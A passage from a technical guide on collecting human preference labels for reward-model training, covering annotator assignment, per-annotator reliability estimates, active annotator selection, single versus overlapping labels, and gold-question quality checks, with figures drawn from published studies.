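The figure of 1.7 is the average number of comparisons per pair of annotators. An item with three labels lets the developer compare three pairs, so 1,000 items give 3,000 comparisons across 1,770 pairs. If the software picks each item's three annotators at random, about 18% of pairs will share no item. In the common block, every item gives a comparison for all 1,770 pairs.

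Random trios of annotators are best for measuring agreement across the project. If the true agreement rate is 73%, 1,000 items are enough to estimate it to within about 2 percentage points. If the items are split equally among ten topics, the margin of error for each topic is about 6 points, small enough to show whether annotators agree far less about medicine than about travel. The developer can also estimate how often each annotator agrees with colleagues in general, to within about 10 points, but can't tell whether two particular annotators tend to agree with each other.

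When all 60 annotators label a common block of items, the developer can measure agreement between any two of them to within about 12 points. The developer can also compare all 1,770 pairs to look for groups, such as 20 annotators who agree with one another about long answers and disagree with the rest. Individual scores are fairer because everyone labels the same items. With 60 labels on each item, the developer can also see whether opinion is split 50–50 or 80–20.

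Its weakness is that it covers only 50 prompts, so the margin of error on the overall agreement rate could be as large as 7 points, and ten topics would get five items each. It is also a poor way to buy training data, because the whole project would cover 9,050 different items, compared with 10,000 under either of the other layouts.

Fixed teams are easy to organise but are the weakest layout for comparing annotators. If one team agrees 85% of the time and another 65%, the first may be more careful or may have had easier items, and the teams have no items in common that would help show which. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues makes a similar point about ranking by paired comparison, where the accuracy of the scores depends on how well connected and balanced the comparisons are.

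OpenAI gave all the WebGPT annotators a common block of about 100 comparison tasks, which the researchers also completed themselves. Annotators agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so the block took each person nearly 17 hours, which would be far too long for a short project.

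A mixture is often the safest choice. The same 3,000 labels could cover 20 items that everyone labels and 600 items that each go to three randomly chosen annotators. Each pair of annotators would then share about 21 items, enough to detect large camps of annotators, and the developer would still measure agreement on 620 prompts.

### A reliability number for each annotator

So far, the assignment rules have ignored what the developer learns about its annotators along the way. Researchers have proposed algorithms that use this information to decide whom to ask next. Most start by giving each annotator a separate value of β, the skill term in Sun, Shen and Ton's version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

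P(annotator j prefers A to B) = sigmoid(β_j × (r_A − r_B))

Here j stands for the annotator, and r_A and r_B are again the scores of the two responses. In the earlier South African example, where the scores differ by 1.5, an annotator with β = 0 picks at random, one with β = 1 picks the better response 82% of the time, and one with β = 2 picks it 95% of the time. A negative β describes someone who usually picks the worse response, perhaps because they have misread the scale.

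The developer has to estimate β from labels. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) does this by comparing annotators on the same pair of responses. If an annotator picks the worse response with probability P, the estimate is ln(1/P − 1). This gives about 1.5 for someone who picks it 18% of the time and about 0.5 for someone who picks it 38% of the time, so the first person's β is about three times the second's. Only the ratio is meaningful, because doubling every β and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

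The formula requires repeated answers from each person, but people asked the same question twice may remember what they said, so a developer would have to use many pairs of similar difficulty instead. Freedman and colleagues tested their method on simulated annotators with β values of 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 steps the mean squared error was 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the better annotator is 1, though they call this accurate.

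A more basic problem is that the formula still gives each response one score for everybody. Suppose 45 annotators like short answers and 15 like thorough ones. The fitted scores will mostly reflect the preferences of the 45, and the other 15 will get low β values, as if they were careless. Freedman and colleagues deliberately leave differences in values out of their method. They also warn that biased estimates could lead a system to ask some groups less often, and suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness limits on who gets asked. β therefore suits questions with a right answer, or labels meant to copy the developer's judgement, but it is a poor basis for choosing whose opinions to collect. A developer can also use β to weight labels after collection, which the section on training covers.

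A single β per person is also crude because reliability can vary by topic. A lawyer, for example, may be reliable about contracts but very unreliable about Python. Some versions of the formula therefore give each annotator a separate β for each topic.

### Active teacher selection

Freedman and colleagues, who call annotators "teachers", explain why an algorithm can learn more from a less reliable annotator than from the most reliable one. An almost perfect annotator will pick the better response every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A less reliable one makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the algorithm can estimate the size of the gap from the number of mistakes.

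The information one label adds about the gap is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the annotator's chance of picking the better response. Here are the values for a wide gap and a narrow one.

| β | Chance of picking the better response, gap of 1 | Information, gap of 1 | Information, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 4.9 |
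| 10 | Nearly 100% | 0.005 | 10.5 |

On the easy pair, the annotator with β = 2 is the most useful in the table, and the one with β = 10 adds almost nothing. On the close pair, usefulness rises with reliability across the whole table. For any pair, more reliability helps until an annotator would pick the better response about 92% of the time, and beyond that it makes the annotator less useful.

Real annotators are probably below that point on most items. If two equally accurate people agree 73% of the time and make their errors independently, each is right about 84% of the time. The argument also assumes that mistakes depend on the size of the gap. People who choose wrongly because they are tired or distracted may do so on easy and hard items alike, in which case their mistakes provide no information about the gap. For most labelling projects, asking the more reliable annotator is still a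 sensible default.

Freedman and colleagues' algorithm also accounts for the cost of asking a teacher. At each step, it either acts on its current estimates or asks a particular teacher. It keeps a probability for each possible set of scores and simulates several steps ahead to estimate which option is likely to give the better result.

The main experiment simulates a program that recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 25 runs on each of 20 versions of the problem, the program earned more reward when it chose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random. With random picks, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

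That test strongly favours the algorithm, because two of the three professors are close to guessing and almost any method that can avoid them will win. The algorithm also beat methods that asked questions on a fixed schedule, but those relied on the professor with β = 0.01, who would recognise even the largest difference in relevance only about 52% of the time. In a screened pool, where nobody guesses at random, the gain from choosing whom to ask would probably be much smaller.

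The second experiment concerns vaccine trials, where the "teachers" are symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests, with costs and accuracies taken from published sources. The algorithm identified the best vaccine while using few expensive tests, but neither experiment involved human annotators.

### Dual active learning

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the item and the annotator together. Their method needs a list of items, an estimate of each annotator's β for each topic, and a small set of labels to start from. It then repeats four steps:

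1. It calculates how much every possible combination of item and annotator would add to its knowledge of the reward model.
2. It picks the combination that would add the most.
3. It asks that annotator to label that item.
4. It updates the reward model with the answer.

The method measures knowledge with a criterion called D-optimality. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward model learns a weight for each feature. The information matrix shows how precisely those weights can be estimated from the labels so far. D-optimality means choosing what to label next to make the determinant of that matrix as large as possible. A larger determinant means that a smaller range of weights fits the data.

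Suppose there are only two features, length and correctness. The labels so far provide 100 units of information about the weight on length and 4 about the weight on correctness. With no overlap between the two, the determinant is their product, 400. One possible label would add 10 units about length, raising the determinant to 110 × 4 = 440. Another would add 2 units about correctness, raising it to 100 × 6 = 600. The method chooses the second because the existing labels provide much less information about correctness.

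The formula in the table above also accounts for differences between annotators. Each label contributes β² × p × (1 − p), multiplied by a term for how the two responses differ. Liu and colleagues prove that the annotator with the highest β isn't always the most informative, and conclude that a developer should not ask only lawyers about legal questions. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows that a less reliable person's errors can help to measure the gap between two responses, but not that someone without legal training would notice a mistake about the law. On close pairs, the expert's label contributes more under the formula.

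The first of three tests of the method was a simulation with 20 artificial annotators, five topics and 10,000 items, from which each method chose 1,000 labels. The average error in the estimated weights was 1.25 when the method chose both item and annotator, 1.48 when it chose only the item, 2.16 when it chose only the annotator and 3.30 when both were chosen at random. In this simulation, choosing good items reduced the error more than choosing good annotators.

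The second test used PRISM's recorded ratings. Liu and colleagues turned them into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the participants into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and used each method to choose 5,000 labels. They used each reward model to pick the best of the two to four responses to a question, and looked up the score a participant had given it. With labels chosen in batches of 50, the picked responses averaged 69.7 under the dual method and 68.7 under random assignment. With batches of 100, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3.

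Liu and colleagues report that both gains are statistically significant, but they are small. Batch size should not affect random assignment, yet random assignment's average differed by about 0.6 points between the two sets of runs, slightly more than the smaller gain. Some gains on outside benchmarks were larger. On one set of easy chat comparisons, the dual method's reward model chose the better response 90.6% of the time, against 79.0% for random assignment. On Python code, the figures were 58.0% and 53.4%.

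PRISM's participants were real people, but they had rated the responses to their own prompts long before, and no algorithm chose which items they received. The method selected groups of participants rather than individuals. The paper doesn't make clear what label the method received when it selected a group that had not rated the item.

The third test used items from Anthropic's early data and from UltraFeedback, another public dataset. Neither has enough information about its annotators, so three language models served as teachers. The dual method again did best, but the test didn't cover what happens when human annotators get tired, log off or leave for a better-paid project.

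A labelling project would face difficulties that these tests avoid. Liu and colleagues estimated the β values from existing data before the selection began. A new project with 60 annotators and 22 topics would have to estimate 1,320 β values, and 12,000 labels would provide only about nine labels for each value. The PRISM test also fixed the scale by setting every group's β on the first topic to 1, which assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic. In simulations, the method performed well when the researchers set the β values too high, but they did not test values that were too low.

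The method also doesn't cap how many items one annotator can label. If one annotator appears to be the most informative on many items, the algorithm will keep choosing that person, which could concentrate the labels among a few people, as happened with WebGPT. The developer would also lose the benefits of random assignment, because the items each person receives would depend on earlier labels. Comparing annotators would then require a separate set of randomly assigned items.

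A developer can cheaply test algorithmic assignment against random assignment. It could have the algorithm assign 2,000 labels, with a cap on how many each person gets, and have the same annotators produce another 2,000 labels on randomly assigned items. It would then train one reward model on each set and compare the models on new items that neither method had chosen. Until someone publishes a test like this with working annotators, random assignment within each skill group is the better-supported choice.

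## Deciding how many annotators label each item

A developer that has paid for 12,000 labels can have one annotator judge each of 12,000 items, or have three annotators judge each of 4,000 items, an overlap of three. Using one annotator per item gives the reward model three times as many items to learn from. With overlap, the developer can use a vote to correct some of the annotators' mistakes and can see which items people disagree about. One label per item is usually better for training a reward model, but some other uses of labels need overlap.

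### What developers do

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had annotators choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. On comparisons with several labels, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label among three annotators agreed 77% of the time. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput".

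Most comparisons for OpenAI's InstructGPT also had one annotator because of the cost, and Ouyang and colleagues list this among the project's limitations. More labels per item would have helped OpenAI find the subjects on which annotators disagree, where no single model is likely to suit everyone.

One label per item still seems to be the norm. In their analysis of the Bradley-Terry formula, Sun and colleagues describe reward modelling data in which each pair of responses gets only one comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a public dataset with four labels per item, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. For training, the researchers randomly kept one label per item "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

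NVIDIA, by contrast, has increased the number of annotators per item. Its first HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 had at least three, with more when they disagreed, and HelpSteer3-Preference had three to five. The extra labels may make more sense for a public dataset, because its users can't go back to the annotators to check a doubtful label.

### How much a vote improves a label

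Let p be the probability that one annotator picks the better response. If three annotators make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.72 this is 0.373 + 0.435, or about 81%. Stiennon and colleagues observed only 77%.

The researchers' own inconsistency could explain most of this gap. The project used their choices as the answer key, but they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The same model can allow for mistakes in the key:

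1. If each researcher is right with probability r, two researchers agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². This equals 0.73 when r is about 0.839.
2. An annotator who is right with probability a agrees with a researcher when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability ar + (1 − a)(1 − r). This equals 0.72 when a is about 0.824.
3. By the majority formula, three such annotators produce the right majority label about 91.8% of the time.
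4. That label agrees with a researcher with probability 0.918 × 0.839 + 0.082 × 0.161, or about 78%.

The prediction is now within one percentage point of the observed 77%. The model also predicts that two annotators will agree with each other 71% of the time, and in the training data they agreed 72%.

These figures come from different subsets of the data, so the close match may be partly luck. The researchers' 73% is for pairs of summaries from one small model, on which single annotators already agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The 73% also has a standard error of 4 points, but a shift of that size in either direction only changes the prediction to 77% or 79%.

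Shared mistakes would produce the same result. Suppose the researchers are always right, but a fifth of the comparisons mislead most annotators, for example because a fluent summary leaves out the main point. Only 20% of annotators choose correctly on these, and 85% do on the rest. One annotator is then right 72% of the time and a majority of three 77% of the time, matching the observed figures. The researchers can't have been right every time, since they disagreed with each other, so their errors must account for some of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues' figures don't show how much.

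It matters which explanation is right, because majority voting makes shared mistakes more common. In this example, a single label is wrong on 80% of the traps, and a majority label is wrong on 90%.

### Three items once, or one item three times

A majority label from three annotators is more accurate than a single label, but the three labels could have gone to three different items. To compare the two options, a developer needs a measure of how much a reward model can learn from a label of a given accuracy.

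Suppose the reward model has to learn that people prefer responses with genuine references. Count each correct label as a vote for this rule and each wrong one as a vote against it. With n labels, the expected lead for the rule is n(2p − 1) votes, while chance moves the total by about √n votes at most. Dividing the lead by √n and squaring the result gives a measure of signal:

signal = n(2p − 1)²

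At p = 0.72, one label has a signal of 0.44², or about 0.19, so three items with one label each have a total signal of 0.58. One item labelled by the majority of three labels, which is right 81% of the time, has a signal of 0.38. Using the three labels on separate items gives about 50% more signal.

Part of the reason is that the third annotator is often unnecessary. At p = 0.72, the first two annotators agree on 60% of items, and the third can't change the result on those items.

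The calculation so far has assumed that items cost nothing. If preparing an item costs as much as c labels, an item labelled once costs as much as c + 1 labels, and an item labelled three times costs as much as c + 3. The last column of the table shows the value of c at which the two options give the same signal per dollar.

| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a majority of three | Signal: three items, one label each | Signal: one item, three labels | Break-even item cost, in labels |
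|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 72% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| 82% | 91% | 1.23 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 |

The 72% row treats the annotators' rate of agreement with the researchers as the annotators' accuracy. If the researchers' errors account for the gap, the annotators' real accuracy was about 82%, and overlap is worthwhile only when an item costs more than twice as much as a label.

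Most items cost far less to obtain than to label. A prompt from the logs is nearly free, and generating two responses usually costs a few cents at most, whereas Lambert puts a human label at a dollar or more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair labelled by its small team, but even these labels probably cost more than the responses.

Items are expensive when a specialist has to write the prompt or hold a long conversation with the model. If a prompt costs $30 and a label $10, then $12,000 buys either 300 items with one label each, for a signal of 58, or 200 items with three labels each, for a signal of 76. In this case the developer should collect three labels per item.

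A developer can also get the same majority labels for less by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree. This takes 2.4 labels per item on average at p = 0.72 and lowers the break-even item cost from 1.1 labels to about 0.45. The vendor has to keep items that need a third label open for longer. The developer should calculate the agreement rate from the first two labels only.

### The theory behind the measure

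*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives the same quantity for models trained directly on preference pairs. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, its upper bound on the trained model's error includes a term proportional to 1 / ((1 − 2ε)√n). Since ε is 1 − p, the term depends on n(2p − 1)². By this measure, about five labels that are right 72% of the time match one perfect label. Because the result is an upper bound, it is only a rough guide to the trade-off.

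An older version of the measure, from Karger, Oh and Shah's *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011), defines a pool's quality as the average of (2p − 1)² over its members. They prove that the number of labels each item needs for a given error rate scales inversely with this quality. If everyone in the pool is right 75% of the time, the quality is 0.25. If half the pool is always right and half guesses, the average accuracy is still 75% but the quality is 0.5, so each item needs about half as many labels. This saving depends on comparing annotators with one another to find the reliable ones and giving their labels more weight, which a simple majority vote does not do.

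Karger and colleagues wanted the right answers to a fixed list of questions, so they could improve their accuracy only by collecting more labels on those questions. A developer training a reward model can collect labels on new items instead.

Dorner and Hardt's *Don't Label Twice* (2024) examines whether to collect more labels per item or label more items when a test set is used to find the more accurate of two classifiers. Classifiers are programs that sort cases into categories, as a reward model does when it picks A or B. If each label is correct with probability p, the measured difference between the classifiers is proportional to 2p − 1. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies this by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5, while labelling three times as many items improves the comparison by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Labelling more items is therefore better whenever labels are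 more accurate than chance. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for any sufficiently large budget. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at smaller budgets.

### When mistakes are not random

All these calculations assume that annotators make independent, random mistakes, and most of them also assume that every item is equally hard.

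Overlap is less useful when items vary in difficulty. If annotators are right 94% of the time on half the items and guess on the other half, their average accuracy is 72%, but a majority of three raises it only to about 74%. Voting adds little on the easy items, where annotators are already usually right, and doesn't help on the items where they are guessing. Dorner and Hardt make the general point that using average accuracy in the majority formula can only overstate the benefit of voting.

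There is some evidence that a good part of the error is random. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged pairs a second time, they chose the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first marked it "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had marked it "slightly better". People who often disagree with themselves would disagree with each other even if they had identical tastes. However, the test was small, and a person can also repeat the same mistake.

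Neither way of spending the budget removes a bias that most annotators share. If they mistake length for thoroughness, the reward model will learn to favour long answers whether it is trained on 12,000 single labels or 4,000 majority labels.

This may explain a result in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), which compared good labels at $1 with weak ones at $0.10 on five language tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to $64, buying only good ones worked best from $1,024 upwards, and a mixture worked best in between. If the weak labels contained only random errors, the signal measure would rank the same kind of label first at every budget. The best choice probably changes because a model with enough data starts to learn the patterns in the weak labels' errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to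 its starting set produced almost no gain. Collecting three votes on the same item may not fix this kind of problem either, but both results suggest that adding more labels without regard to their quality won't always help.

### Experiments with a fixed number of labels

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared labelling 12,000 items once each with labelling 4,000 items three times each. They simulated each way of spending the budget by sampling from existing datasets in which every example had several labels. The table shows the average score across the models they trained, which ranged from a simple word-based model to a language model with 750 million parameters. The last column uses 12,000 examples with the datasets' own final labels, which would have cost several times the budget.

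| Task | 12,000 examples, one label | 4,000 examples, majority of three | 12,000 examples, final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a news article | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

Single labels gave better results with every model on every task. Some of the gaps are no larger than the usual variation between training runs, especially for question answering, but single labels are unlikely to have done better in all 11 comparisons by chance.

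The gaps are also small. If annotators were right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, the single labels would have about 70% more signal, yet here they improved the average score by less than two points. Extra data helps less once a model has learned the main patterns. A developer that needs overlap for another reason can therefore probably use it without lowering the score much.

Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise using the same 12,000 labels. They collected one label on each of 10,000 examples, trained a model, and used the remaining 2,000 labels to get two more labels on each of the 1,000 examples where the original label differed most from the model's predictions. This scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than single labels alone. Relabelling 1,000 random examples did worse than both approaches. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels the method picked out were wrong.

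*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also argues for choosing which labels to check instead of checking at random. *ActiveLab* (2023) tested a method that chooses at each step whether to label a new example or relabel an old one, and found that relabelling helped more when annotators were less reliable. With preferences, however, relabelling surprising items and keeping the majority label can remove unusual but sincere opinions as well as mistakes.

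*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) addresses a common objection to single labels, that without overlap nobody can tell who is reliable. Its algorithm trains a model on all the labels, checks how often each annotator agrees with the model's predictions, and then trains again with more weight on the reliable annotators. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of labels, one label per item is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The proof doesn't show whether this holds at 72%, but in the paper's experiments single labels also did best at much lower accuracy.

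One of those experiments used ten kinds of image and simulated annotators. About a fifth of the annotators were always right, and the rest guessed. Khetan and colleagues' algorithm did best with one label per image, while a standard method that judges annotators only by comparing them with each other improved as the overlap rose from one label per image to five. So with a very unreliable pool, the advantage of single labels depended on the training method. The algorithm also needs many labels from each person, so it would have little data on each annotator in a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, which has about 19 labels per annotator.

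Dorner and Hardt cite earlier work by Sheng and colleagues (2008), who found that when labels were very noisy, some decision trees, a simpler kind of model, learned more from repeated labels than from single ones.

The most relevant experiment for preference labelling comes from Meta, which trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging. They trained reward models on three versions of the resulting data and tested each model on two sets of held-out pairs. The table shows how often the reward model that scores each reply separately matched the annotators' choices.

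| Labels used for training | Test pairs with one random label | Test pairs with unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only pairs with unanimous labels | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All pairs, all three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| All pairs, one random label | 60.2% | 71.0% |

One random label per pair worked as well as either alternative on the unanimous test pairs, although it used only a third of the labels Meta had collected. A second kind of reward model, which reads both replies together, gave similar results. The comparison understates the case for single labels, because Meta could have collected the other two thirds on new pairs. Nie and colleagues don't report margins of error for these figures, and they warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

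### Overlap in test sets

Mistakes in a test set's labels make every reward model look worse than it is. If the labels are right 72% of the time, a reward model that is right 80% of the time will match them on only 63% of items, and a perfect one on only 72%. The mistakes also shrink the differences between models, so an improvement from 70% to 80% appears as one from 59% to 63%.

Meta's results show this effect. Training seemed to achieve almost nothing on the test pairs with one random label, but it raised accuracy by about four points on the unanimous pairs. Nie and colleagues conclude that several labels per item are essential for measuring improvement.

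Meta did not compare equal budgets, so this result may not contradict Dorner and Hardt. It built both test sets from pairs with three labels each, so a single-label test that cost the same could have had three times as many pairs. The unanimous set also left out all the pairs that annotators disagreed about, which are probably the hardest to predict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) did compare equal budgets. Rating a set of documents once each gave a more stable ranking of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

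The right overlap therefore depends on what the test is for. A developer comparing two reward models should collect one label per item on as many items as it can. A developer reporting a reward model's accuracy, or building a small test set to reuse for months, should collect at least three per item. A test set of 1,000 items with three labels each would use only 6% of a 50,000-label order.

A team that tests a reward model should report the model's score on all test items as well as on the unanimous ones. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students labelled each test item, and the team discarded the 15% on which their preferences conflicted. A high score on the remaining items shows that a reward model can handle the clear cases, but doesn't measure how it handles the discarded ones.

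### Overlap for calibration

Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to check whether annotators understood the task the same way. They used the results as a rough measure of quality and showed annotators the cases where they disagreed.

If a developer with 50,000 labels uses 15% of them on items that get three labels each, the dataset loses only about 5% of its signal at p = 0.72, compared with labelling every item once.

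For checking individual annotators, the number of items they share with others matters more than the percentage. If someone labels 200 items and 15% are shared, that person's agreement rate has a margin of error of about 16 points, which is too wide to justify a warning or a bonus. With 100 shared items, the margin falls to about 9 points. A sensible rule is to give each long-term annotator about 100 shared items, starting in the first week. For people who will label only a few dozen items, the developer should measure agreement across the whole pool instead of scoring individuals.

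### Overlap on contested topics

If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, a majority vote among three annotators will favour the less popular response 35% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes about 65 annotators. Using three annotators is therefore a poor way to settle a question on which people are divided, even though it looks more careful than using one.

Single labels can work here if each comes from a randomly chosen member of the population the developer wants to represent. The reward model predicts a probability, so from many similar items it can learn that about 60% of people prefer one kind of answer. To check that prediction, the developer could choose 100 typical contested items and have 50 people label each. This would use 5,000 labels and estimate the split on each item to within about 14 points. To compare groups, the developer needs about 50 people from each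 group to label each item.

Extra annotators are more useful when they look for problems as well as vote. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns what an AI agent should reveal about people, two to six annotators, most often two, judged each training prompt. Each chose a response, marked whether either response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task required, and explained the choice. If two annotators each notice 70% of leaks independently, together they notice 91%. Two annotators are a reasonable minimum for this kind of work, and the developer should investigate any leak that either reports rather than take a vote.

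### Overlap for measuring disagreement

Two labels per item are enough to estimate the agreement rate for a whole project, as long as the items are a random sample. About 1,500 items give a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points.

Measuring how divided people are about a particular item takes far more labels. Three annotators are unanimous 25% of the time on an item that splits the public 50–50, and 52% of the time on one that splits it 80–20. Three matching labels are therefore weak evidence that nearly everyone agrees.

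*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) studied tests that account for this variation in human responses. Simulations based on seven datasets showed that, for a fixed total number of labels, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. Dorner and Hardt favour a single label because they assume that each item has one correct answer, the one most of the population would choose. The tests in the simulations also measure the spread of opinion.

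The number of labels needed rises further when the same people label many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each annotator's habits across items, such as a tendency to be strict. This raised the best number of annotators per item, on one measure of error, from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxic comments. A developer that wants reliable soft labels for individual items should plan for at least 20 annotators per item, preferably closer to 100 for safety judgements, and limit this work to a small set of items.

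## Checking the annotators' work during collection

A developer can't read every label it buys, so it checks its annotators before they start, in their first batch and at intervals afterwards. Most checks compare an annotator's choices with a standard, such as a fixed answer, a researcher's choice or the other annotators' labels. These checks are useful only if the standard suits the purpose of the labels.

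### Entry tests and calibration batches

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues labelled many comparisons themselves before testing anyone. They also hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

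An entry test catches people who can't do the task or have misunderstood it, but it is usually too short to rank the rest. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a candidate whose long-run agreement with the researchers is 65% passes about 25% of the time, and one whose long-run agreement is 80% fails about 20% of the time.

The person who passes the entry test may also not be the person who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms. One advert it examined included a screenshot of an account dashboard on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Whoever buys such an account may lack the original owner's language or degree. Mixing a few entry-test items into later work might reveal a sudden drop in skill.

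The calibration batch is the annotators' first real work, and the developer reads it closely to see whether they are applying the instructions as intended. This can reveal a mistake that nearly all of them make, which would not show up as disagreement between annotators.

A check made at the start can't reveal later changes in annotators' standards. Stiennon and colleagues therefore included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. If annotators began to prefer one source more often, their standards had probably shifted. How often they preferred each source stayed roughly constant. With 500 such comparisons in each batch, chance would be unlikely to produce a change of more than about 6 percentage points between two batches.

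### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose accepted answer is fixed in advance. The developer or vendor mixes gold questions in with ordinary items. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Scale AI made them for an early OpenAI project. A few trusted annotators labelled a large set of items, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed. Freelancers then received these items among their ordinary work, and Scale filtered out those who did badly on them.

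The gold questions used text from the original model, so they became easier to recognise as the model in training changed. Scale also had to pay for answers that were not used for training, and Ziegler and colleagues say these could easily cost more than the training labels in a short project.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study gold questions as an incentive as well as a measurement. Their model has three steps:

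1. The company offers a base payment, plus a bonus for passing a test on some number of gold questions, n.
2. The annotator chooses how much effort to make, which the company can't see. In one version, effort is the probability of judging an item properly instead of picking at random.
3. The company estimates the annotator's effort from the gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

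The annotator is assumed to dislike both effort and financial risk. More gold questions make the estimate more precise, so an annotator who is comfortably above the pass mark can make less effort with little risk of losing the bonus. To prevent this, the company has to set the mark close to the level of effort it wants, and then some people who make that effort will fail through bad luck.

Liu and colleagues prove that, even with the best pass mark and bonus, this chance of failure shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. If the chance is 10% with 50 gold questions, it would be about 4.3% with 200. If annotators never adjusted their effort, it would fall exponentially, to about 0.01% with 200.

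The theorem doesn't determine how many gold questions a project needs. Liu and colleagues suggest "a few tens or up to a hundred", because a very small set is easier for annotators to game. They also want gold questions to have answers that are known with certainty and to look like the other items, so that annotators can't pick them out and work carefully only on those.

To find suitable gold questions, they use a reward model to pick the pairs it is most confident about, and suggest that experts check them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. These are also the easiest pairs, so an annotator who gets them right is paying attention but may still be poor at close calls, such as choosing between two plausible legal answers. A developer could add some harder gold questions on which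 several experts had independently agreed.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged which response was safer in nine items, two of which were gold questions. Half saw gold questions that looked like ordinary items. The others saw the same two items with an added line telling them which response to select. Everyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment.

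| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven items: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven items: missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells the annotator what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between good and weaker annotators was 11 points on the ordinary-looking questions and 7 on the instructed ones. With 45 people in each half, the difference between those gaps could easily be chance. Because everyone was offered the bonus, the experiment also doesn't show whether gold questions made anybody work harder.

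### What 50 gold questions can show

Suppose an annotator answers 40 of 50 gold questions correctly, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the annotator's long-run accuracy could plausibly be from 69% to 91%.

Suppose the pass mark is 35 out of 50. An annotator with a true rate of 80% fails about 3% of the time, so in a pool of 200 such annotators about six would fail by bad luck. An annotator with a true rate of 65% passes about 28% of the time. With a pass mark of 70 out of 100, the first annotator's chance of failing drops to less than 1% and the second's chance of passing drops to about 17%.

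Fifty gold questions would add only about 4% to the work of an annotator with 1,300 tasks, the average for InstructGPT. Fifty is too many for someone who labels only 20 items, but two or three could still help to judge the pool of annotators as a whole.

Gold questions also need accepted answers, which may not exist when the labels are meant to record opinions. A developer could still include a few items where one response is in the wrong language or ignores the prompt, but these only test whether the annotator read the item.

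### Agreement with the buyer's own researchers

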